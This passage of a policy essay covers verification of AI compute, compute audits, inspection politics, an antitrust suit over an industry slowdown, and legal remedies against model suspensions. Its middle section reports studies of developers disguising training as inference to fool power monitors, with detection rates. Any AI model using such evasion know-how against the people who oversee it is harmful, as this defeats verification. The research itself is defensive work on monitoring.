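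Engineers are now building parts of the system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps to help re-run work from a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has attached instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, but the paper gives no results from either project. IFP wants American officials and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre.

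Researchers have published more results on power monitoring. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight models, did 24 kinds of non-AI work, or was idle. Their software sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stands out mainly because the chip regularly updates the model's weights, which it never does during inference.

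Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer who escaped detection would still train more slowly. The study covers only one chip, though, and the method requires inspectors to install their own probe and probably to stay on site.

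Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different method on the same type of chip. The software learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so nobody has to predict how a developer might cheat. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the method needs a complete and genuine sample of the declared work, and it can fail without warning if the sample is bad. Both sides would therefore need to supervise the sampling.

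One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very good for one chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A checker could discard most of these by counting only alarms that occur on thousands of chips at once, since frontier training needs that many. Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, so it can't show how well this would work.

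Other researchers are studying less intrusive measurements. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether the regular rhythm of a training run is visible in an entire site's power draw. If it is, inspectors could stay out of the server rooms. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation could have occurred given a power record, but leaves open whether such limits are useful.

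These tools aren't ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by a blogger who says he isn't an expert, sensibly argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors and satellites could confirm the shutdown, and the new tools would allow the data centres to restart.

### Accounting for compute in public

Checks could begin with companies' own records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research depends on knowing how a company divides its compute, because otherwise the company could do the restricted research on chips that nobody was monitoring.

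The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose could supply this information. A company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimate how much of its compute was idle. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of about 30 research projects chosen at random from those it had classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the report.

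In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and about a fifth on serving customers. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year.

Dean and Larsen put the error at about 6%, assuming stronger auditing, and mean this to hold even if a company tries hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, the true figure could be 21% when the company reports 15%. For OpenAI at its size in December 2025, the difference would be about 105,000 H100-equivalents. The audit could confirm a cut from two-thirds to a fifth, but it might miss a secret project as large as the imaginary data centre. Dean and Larsen say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

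The public would see only a few percentages, but the auditor could see the log, which would identify the code and data behind each research job. The log would also include users' conversations unless the company had promised not to keep them. A jointly secured cluster could do some of the sorting without showing this material to anyone. But Dean and Larsen admit they can't define capabilities research precisely, so someone would have to examine the borderline cases.

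### Giving inspectors full access instead

AI Frontiers argues that governments don't need to wait for technology that protects secrets. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read messages, work logs, code and records of compute use, but not change anything. The companies already keep most of these records. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggested the idea. On this view, little secrecy would be lost, because employees change jobs, talk and publish, and both governments can already steal much of what they want.

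Giving inspectors full access is probably the quickest way to get strong verification if both governments badly want it. But a company whose methods sometimes leak still has more to lose by handing all of them over. The essay compares the plan to American and Russian inspectors counting nuclear warheads, but in those inspections the host could cover the warheads, so visitors learned the number and not the design. Full access would also make it matter a great deal who the inspectors were, which a narrow check is meant to avoid. A Chinese inspector could take home what she learned, and a small country with no inspectors in the building would have to believe her.

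Even so, the argument weakens the case for waiting. Scher and Thiergart also think physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Governments could start with intrusive inspections of a few sites and switch to sealed checks as the devices proved reliable.

### What people would still have to decide

If the engineering succeeds, routine checks could expose very little confidential information, but someone would still have to choose the rules. A computer can confirm that a training run used less compute than a set limit, but not whether that limit is right. Baker and colleagues recommend reviewing such limits periodically. Whoever wrote the tests would have a lot of influence over the results, even without seeing a model.

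Sealed checks are also least helpful when the result is "fail", because that result alone doesn't distinguish a secret training run from a faulty sensor, a rounding difference or a clerical mistake. To find the cause, human investigators would want to see intermediate results, each of which could reveal some of the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work, since the operators could wipe the AI's memory afterwards, but both sides would first have to trust the auditing system.

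Until then, Baker and colleagues suggest that the checker first ask for an explanation. If doubts remained, it could investigate further, demand more intrusive measures, ask for a temporary halt, or impose a partial penalty. At each stage someone would have to decide whether the explanation was good enough, and whether to blame the developer, the cloud company or the government behind them. Cryptography could stop one government from imposing a penalty alone, but it couldn't make several governments agree on one or a powerful country accept it.

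## Whether inspection rights would entrench those with the most compute

A government that leads in compute may accept a verification system because it expects to do the inspecting. Critics of such systems worry that this would turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Their argument has four premises:

1. The parties with the most compute would be the inspectors.
2. Inspecting others would bring them advantages.
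3. These advantages would last longer than the lead they would have had anyway.
4. Nothing else in the system would offset them.

The argument works only if all four are true, and whether they are depends heavily on how the inspection system is designed. The argument is convincing against a system in which the leader inspects everyone else without being inspected itself. It is much weaker against equal inspections combined with a common ceiling on compute.

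### Who would do the inspecting

Most government-led plans would make the countries with the most compute the inspectors. Under Plan A, the United States and China would inspect each other. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips through electricity use and suppliers' sales records, before moving them to licensed data centres. Under allied control, the United States would do most of the inspecting. Even an international inspectorate would give the leading countries extra weight if it copied the IAEA's rules on Board seats.

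However, inspecting a data centre does not take much compute. METR has worked inside four of the five largest developers with very little compute of its own. Those with the most compute do have bargaining power, because no agreement can cover their chips without their consent, and they can demand the role of inspector in return.

The text of an agreement would largely settle whether this premise is true, because it would show who appoints and pays the inspectors and whether a country can reject them by nationality. The premise would be false if Brazilian or Swiss inspectors regularly led visits to American and Chinese sites.

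### Exemption from inspection

The most obvious advantage an inspecting country could have is exemption from inspection, which the five nuclear-weapon states largely have under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But powerful countries have also accepted equal terms. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other for 13 years. Each could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Neither would have accepted one-way inspections, but a country with few chips has less power to refuse them.

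**Deterring an exempt inspector.** Suppose a party would gain 10 units by secretly breaking a limit, and would lose 40 if inspectors caught it and the other members punished it. It has a reason to comply if the probability of detection times 40 is at least 10, so the probability of detection must be at least 25%.

| Party | Chance of detection | Penalty if caught | Expected penalty | Gain from cheating |
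|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | 25% | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Exempt inspector | 0% | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Member with a veto over punishment | Even 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Three independent inspections, each with a 10% chance of catching the ordinary member, would be enough to deter it, because together they would catch it about 27% of the time. No number of inspections would deter the member with a veto. A country without a veto would also be harder to deter if its friends could block punishment half the time. Its expected penalty on being caught would fall to 20, and the chance of detection would have to reach 50%.

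Detection also depends on the size of the violation. A commenter on *additional research for plan a* quotes the Plan A team's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous proof. The diversion would matter little if China gained little from such a small amount of compute.

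The calculation leaves out penalties outside the treaty, such as a scandal at home or the loss of allies. These would restrain an exempt inspector to some extent, but they would exist without a treaty too, so they are no reason to grant the exemption. To find out whether exemptions are worthwhile, researchers could compare violations at exempt and inspected sites, though they would have to rely on leaks and national intelligence for the exempt ones.

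### Learning rivals' methods

Inspectors can use their access to spy. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Many of the inspectors were on loan from governments, and the body that replaced them hired its own staff instead. Friedman says in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's members would still have to trust the other side, among other things, not to use inspections for intelligence.

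In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched reports from East German informants between 1970 and 1989 with productivity in different industries. They found that spying narrowed West Germany's productivity lead, and that most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality reports.

But East Germany was the follower, and a leader generally has less to learn from its rivals than they have to learn from it. Inspections that leaked methods in both directions would therefore tend to help those with less compute catch up. Full publication would have a similar effect. *total research transparency would be nice* says that full publication would eliminate nearly all of the leading companies' hugely valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China.

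Leaks could still favour the leader if only the leader learned from them. Suppose one developer has 75 units of compute, another has 10, and someone discovers a method that halves the compute a given model needs. The larger developer can do 7.5 times as much as the smaller one if both learn the method, but 15 times as much if only the larger one does.

Some information may be fairly safe to share. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that sharing the industry's general technical measurements is unlikely to alter the balance, because most or all frontier companies in both countries probably already understand them. Confidential checks would reduce the danger further. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research now could lower the security concerns and the costs.

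A practice inspection could test whether inspectors learn anything useful about a developer's methods. Afterwards, the inspectors would write down everything they had learned about those methods, and a separate team would try to use it to improve a model. If the team gained nothing, the inspectors' knowledge of rivals' methods would be a weak reason to fear them.

### Thresholds and fixed costs

A rule that costs every company the same amount is a bigger burden for a small one. If compliance cost $20 million a year in lawyers, audits and security staff, it would add 0.2% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion a year and 20% to those of one that spends $100 million. Governments have too little experience with compute rules for anyone to have measured this effect, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of regulation.

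In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Within a week, the websites had reduced their use of these suppliers for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

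The same law seems to have had a larger effect on new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that new arrivals fell by half. These figures measure lost apps rather than concentration, and many of the apps that left probably had few users.

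Cement may be a better comparison for data centres because both need very large investments before a company can sell anything. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), Stephen Ryan studied the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, using data on cement plants to model when companies would enter, expand or leave the market. The amendments substantially raised the cost of entry, and he estimated the loss to the cement market at between $810 million and $3.2 billion, not counting the benefits of cleaner air. He also concluded that established companies benefited overall because they faced fewer new competitors.

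Other studies found weaker effects, or effects that did not fall mainly on the smallest firms. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, estimated that American firms spent an average of 1.34% of their wage bills on staff who did compliance work between 2002 and 2014. The burden was heaviest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lighter at smaller and larger ones. *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018), by Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, compared federal regulation in different industries with the rate at which new firms appeared. It found that federal regulation explained little or none of the decline in entrepreneurship.

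Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, points out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. But an industry can thrive with very few companies, as the large passenger aircraft industry does.

Legislators can exempt small firms by setting a threshold, but a threshold can also discourage growth. Many French labour laws begin to apply when a company has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, found unusually many firms just below that size in French records from 1995 to 2007, and estimated that the rules acted like a 2.3% tax on labour. A compute threshold could likewise lead a promising developer to keep its training runs just small enough to avoid inspection.

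The level of the threshold also affects which developers the rules cover. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues said that renting compute for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, so no start-up or university would reach that threshold. Their assumptions (H100 chips running at 30% of peak speed and costing about $5.60 an hour) imply a cost of about $520 million. At $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $190 million, and reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cost about $19 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. If legislators leave a threshold unchanged, smaller developers will gradually reach it as compute gets cheaper. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold at least every year.

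Compliance costs could plausibly entrench the largest developers, but they would most likely hurt a challenger just above the threshold, not a tiny company. Plan A's monitoring hardware would burden large and small sites about equally, since it would add a small percentage to the cost of each data centre. To measure the effect, governments could publish each developer's compliance costs as a share of its spending and count how many developers cross the threshold for the first time before and after the rules take effect.

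### Control of halt switches

A government that can shut down another country's chips may gain influence without ever doing so. Its partners might make concessions on trade or defence because they can't risk losing service. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that governments could tie verification to enforcement because compute can be withheld, and that this already makes compute contested. The June 2026 withdrawals gave other countries a reason to worry, although the US government used export controls rather than a device inside the chips.

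Customers may also leave if they fear that a supplier could cut off or degrade their service. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately made GPS less accurate for civilian users everywhere. The European Union wanted a navigation system that Washington couldn't degrade, so it built Galileo, and China built BeiDou. American control encouraged these competitors, which later weakened that control. But Galileo didn't offer its first services until 2016, so the American advantage lasted a long time. Sastry and colleagues expect similar pressure from chip controls, because a country that can't get chips has a stronger reason to build a separate supply chain.

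If the United States and China could each halt the other's chips, neither would gain much advantage over the other, but both would gain an advantage over everyone who bought chips from them. If buyers paid more for a slower chip that no foreign government could halt, or made concessions they wouldn't otherwise have made, that would be good evidence of this advantage.

### Control of definitions

Whoever defines the terms can influence the result of an inspection. Suppose a rule limits capabilities research to 15% of a developer's compute. A developer spends 10% on work that plainly counts and another 10% on making its models cheaper to run. It passes if the second kind of work counts as product development and fails if it counts as capabilities research. An inspector could choose the definition that favored its own country's companies without falsifying any measurements.

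Companies have used safety standards against competitors. In 1980, the American association that writes the National Electrical Code was due to vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, a pipe that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to the steel makers' conduct.

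The steel makers eventually lost, so this kind of abuse can be corrected. But the manufacturer was able to go to court, and the dispute took eight years. An AI developer that lost a similar vote in an international body might have no court to turn to, and its technology would be long out of date after eight years.

The best test would be to give the same anonymized logs of computing jobs to panels from several countries, some with frontier developers and some without. If panels classified borderline jobs in ways that helped their own countries' companies, controlling the definitions would be an advantage.

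### The September 2026 antitrust suit

American companies face a version of the same question when they try to agree on a pace of development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down for safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*).

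The plaintiffs say the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want a jury trial, an order to stop the conduct and treble damages (three times their losses). They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that a slower race would leave subscribers with worse products for the same money.

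The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to companies choosing "collective restraint" over individual accountability. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation. They trace the alleged agreement to the July statement by employees of leading AI companies.

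None of the four companies had replied to the Associated Press by the day after the filing, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), so their position has to be inferred from public statements. Amodei wrote that the government should mediate, or at least enable, safety talks between developers, with a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said the company didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk, and OpenAI's decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent.

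Competition experts are wary of an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel about one and quoted seven anonymous answers. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Only one of the seven was open to an exemption. One respondent warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that regulators are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended on safety grounds.

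Outside the panel, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). The Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

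On the other side, Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may prevent useful joint testing and information sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked regulators for clear safe harbours for AI safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows more coordination than this debate suggests.

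The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which backs many start-ups, favours safe harbours for shared tests and warnings about misuse, but says regulators should remain highly suspicious when competitors share plans for prices, output or innovation (a16z, 2026). There is good evidence for this concern. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to publish what individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that buyers would find better deals. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) concluded that the figures had helped the sellers compete less fiercely. Public reports on how AI companies divide their compute might have a similar effect. Publishing only past totals would reduce that risk, but the Danish figures also described past sales.

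The suit doesn't show that a joint slowdown would entrench the four defendants. They used about 84% of the compute of the five largest developers in December 2025, but neither Meta nor any Chinese company is a defendant. If only the four slowed down, these rivals could catch up. To protect their lead, the four would need a rule that also bound their rivals, which a government with inspection rights could enforce. This is a good reason for legislators, rather than the companies, to set the limits.

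### Whether the advantages would outlast an ordinary lead

An inspector's advantage entrenches it only if the inspector would otherwise have lost its lead sooner, so the right comparison is with a world where nobody verifies anything. The rules also matter at least as much as who inspects.

In a hypothetical example, three actors have 75, 15 and 10 units of compute. An agreement that froze each at its present level would keep the largest at 7.5 times the smallest. A common ceiling of 20 units would cut the largest to 20 and leave the others unchanged, so the ratio would fall to 2. The largest actor's share of all the compute in use would fall from 75% to 44%.

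A freeze may leave the smallest actor better or worse off than a race would, depending on who would have grown faster. In the table, the faster actor doubles its compute each year and the slower one adds 50%.

| After two years | Largest | Smallest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 75 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Ceiling of 20, smallest doesn't grow | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Race, largest grows faster | 300 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
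| Race, smallest grows faster | 169 | 40 | 4.2 |

If the ceiling covered only research and training, it would equalise less than the ratio of 2 suggests, because the largest actor could use its other 55 units to serve customers and spend the profits on hiring better researchers. The largest actor would also have the strongest reason to refuse the ceiling.

At present the race looks more like the third row than the fourth. If the United States kept acquiring 78% of new compute, its share of the world total would rise from 72% to about 76% in a year at current growth rates. A freeze today would therefore hold the US share slightly below the level it would otherwise reach. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute have also increased their share with no inspection rights in place.

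However, newcomers can also enter during a race. A freeze in 2023 would have kept out xAI (now SpaceXAI), which was founded that year and was one of the five largest frontier developers by the end of 2025.

The value of a lead in compute could also change. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If progress is fast and the premium is large, the US government will have the incentive and the ability to restrict access to the best systems, and the world will divide into haves and have-nots even if nobody inspects data centres. If the premium stays small, other countries can do well with cheaper models, and a rule that fixed everyone's share of compute would do them less harm.

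Someone who expects a race to end with a single superintelligence should therefore worry less about an unequal inspection system than someone who expects followers to stay close behind. Researchers could test whether inspection rights entrench the leaders by tracking compute shares, and the gap between the best models and their cheaper rivals, for several years before and after an agreement. If the gap was shrinking before the agreement and then stopped, but kept shrinking in parts of the industry the agreement didn't cover, the rules would probably be the reason.

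### What could offset the advantages

The other parties would need something that grew with the inspectors' advantages. Plan A offers several candidates, including published research and compute for middle powers.

A modest transfer of compute could narrow the gap considerably. If the actor with 75 units gave 10 of them to the smallest actor, it would lose about 13% of its compute, but its lead would fall from 7.5 times to 3.25 times. The leader could also publish research without giving up any chips, although a follower would still need enough compute to use it.

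These benefits may never arrive. Inspectors would have their powers from the first day, but data centres for middle powers would take years to build, and a leading country might lose interest in keeping its promises once everyone had accepted inspection. An agreement could address this by making inspection rights expire each year unless the leading countries had delivered the promised compute. Those that broke their word would lose access to other countries' sites, though this threat would be weak if they cared only about inspecting each other.

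This premise is the easiest to test once a system is running. Members could count the chips that had arrived, and a developer outside the leading countries could try to build a comparable model from the published research using the same amount of compute. If the attempt failed because the leaders had left out something essential, publication would do little to offset their advantage.

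## What recourse inspected and excluded parties could have

Anyone the system harms needs somewhere to complain, including a country that accepts inspection but never receives the compute it was promised. An inspected developer may see its secrets leak, or lose weeks of work to a wrong finding. A country or company outside the system may find that it can't buy chips or use a model it depends on. A worker or citizen may report a real violation that the authorities then ignore.

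A remedy for an inspected or excluded party needs five things: notice of the decision, the reasons for it, a reviewer who didn't make it, a deadline for the review, and the power to reverse the decision or award compensation. A company that doesn't know the reasons can't rebut them, and a favourable judgment two years later is little use to a developer whose chips are out of date by then.

| | Inspected developer | Party refused chips or models | Worker or citizen reporting a violation |
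|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The finding, the site and the date a penalty starts | Published criteria and a written refusal | Confirmation that the authority has the report |
| Reasons | The readings behind the finding | The criterion it failed | Why the authority did or didn't act |
| Reviewer | Experts who took no part in the inspection | A court or panel outside the supplier's government | Someone outside both the company and the agency |
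| Deadline | Days, if chips are standing idle | Weeks | Weeks, or hours if people are in danger |
| Result | A restart and payment for lost time | A new decision, or delivery | An investigation, and protection from retaliation |

Leaks are the hardest harm to repair because nobody can make a rival forget what it has learned. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a commission for disputes over confidentiality, and the inspectorate's head can waive an official's immunity after a serious breach. But the organisation that implements the convention isn't liable for leaks by its staff, so a company could get no money from it even if the inspector is punished. An AI treaty could do better by requiring its richest members to pay into a compensation fund before inspections begin.

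### Export controls in American courts

Most decisions by US federal agencies come under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public on many new rules and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from the act's main provisions on both procedure and judicial review, with two exceptions that mostly concern penalties. A company accused of an illegal export gets a formal hearing before the Commerce Department can fine it, but a company that suddenly needs a licence has no right to such a hearing.

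Courts had more freedom to review export-control decisions while an older export law had lapsed and the government kept the controls going under emergency powers. The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that the emergency-powers law did not address judicial review, and that the Administrative Procedure Act allows review unless another statute provides for it or rules it out. Congress restored the exemption from review under that act in 2018.

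A challenger can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second argument to a Hail Mary pass, meaning that it rarely succeeds. Someone challenging the June 2026 withdrawals would have a stronger case than most on this argument, because it is legally unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. But a judge probably couldn't overturn the order just because the evidence of danger seemed weak.

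In March 2021 a federal judge stopped the Defense Department from barring American investment in the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, largely because the evidence linking the company to China's military was thin. The department agreed to remove Xiaomi from its list two months later. Xiaomi had relied on the Administrative Procedure Act. Because of the exemption, it could not have made that argument if the Commerce Department had cut off its supply of American chips on the same evidence.

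Foreign customers have even less recourse. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so a hospital in another country that lost access to Fable 5 would have almost no grounds for a challenge in an American court. Commerce's regulations allow 45 days to appeal against many of its decisions, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the same bureau whose decision is being appealed.

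Officials have also tried to widen a separate exemption for foreign affairs. In 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a notice placing trade matters under that exemption. One lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) said courts would decide what the exemption covers.

Inspected and excluded parties currently lack even notice of the rules, because, as Conner points out, the administration still hasn't published its framework for reviewing frontier models. A nonprofit watchdog has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If the watchdog wins, outsiders may at least learn which rules the government is applying.

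### Challenging the European Commission

A developer has much stronger rights against the European Commission. Before fining the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. For other measures, Article 94 of the Act applies the EU's product-safety procedure, which requires the Commission to give exact reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a response. In an emergency, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

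The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, and usually has two months to do so. The court can annul the decision if the Commission lacked the authority, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. It has more freedom over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase. The AI Act describes an instruction to restrict or withdraw a model as a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one, so the court would probably treat it as a decision it can review.

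A withdrawn model would normally stay off the market during the case. To bring it back sooner, the developer would have to persuade a judge that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm, and EU judges rarely accept lost revenue as irreparable. The wait can be very long. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and Intel didn't finally win its court challenge until 2024.

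Winning in court doesn't guarantee compensation either. In 2002 the General Court annulled the Commission's ban on a merger between two French electrical companies, Schneider and Legrand. Schneider had meanwhile agreed to sell Legrand and claimed about €1.7 billion for its losses, but in 2009 the Court of Justice limited its compensation to some of its costs in the reopened merger proceedings. A developer that lost several months of sales because of an authority's mistake might fare no better.

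The hospital would struggle here too, because someone who isn't the target of a Commission decision must usually show that it affects them directly and individually, and the hospital is one of many customers. The EU's scientific panel can warn the Commission about a dangerous model, but a citizen who thinks the Commission has ignored the warning has very little chance of forcing it to act.

### Whether officials should need a judge's approval first

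In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require the government to go to court before blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the Commerce Department would ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other department or official could suspend one. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

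Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a rule after June, when officials gave the company only verbal evidence. The draft would have required officials to present that evidence to a judge before the models went offline.

Safety advocates found Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft "arguably makes it legally *harder*" to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Critics also worried about the independent evaluators who would look for dangers, because the draft sets no standards for them and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI said evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after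 a safety backlash*.

Anthropic called the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people take a circulated bill to be what its author is asking for.

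*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use before any hearing, on a preliminary judgement that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it.

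The Secretary could then issue a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could challenge the final order in court, but it would stay in force unless a judge suspended it, and judges could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Before the final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the law itself.

The bill meets most of the requirements for a good remedy. Its main weakness is that the Secretary could choose the officer who conducts the hearing, so a developer might wait more than six weeks before anyone independent looked at the evidence. The emergency section also does not provide compensation for a developer if the order turns out to be wrong.

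The two bills are more alike than the dispute suggests, since both require an imminent danger and set nearly the same thresholds for deaths and damage. The FRONTIER Act would also stop other officials, including the president, from using different powers against a model on the same grounds, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The important difference is whether the model stays available while the facts are uncertain. Anthropic's draft keeps it available until the government persuades a judge, whereas the FRONTIER Act keeps it off until the developer persuades the Secretary or a judge.

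The critics are right that this could matter a lot in an emergency. But requiring a judge's approval needn't be slow if the law lets judges act on incomplete evidence, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. Requiring proof of imminent danger is a bigger obstacle, because officials may have good reason to worry about a training run months before it could hurt anyone. Neither bill has passed, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee.

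### The World Trade Organization

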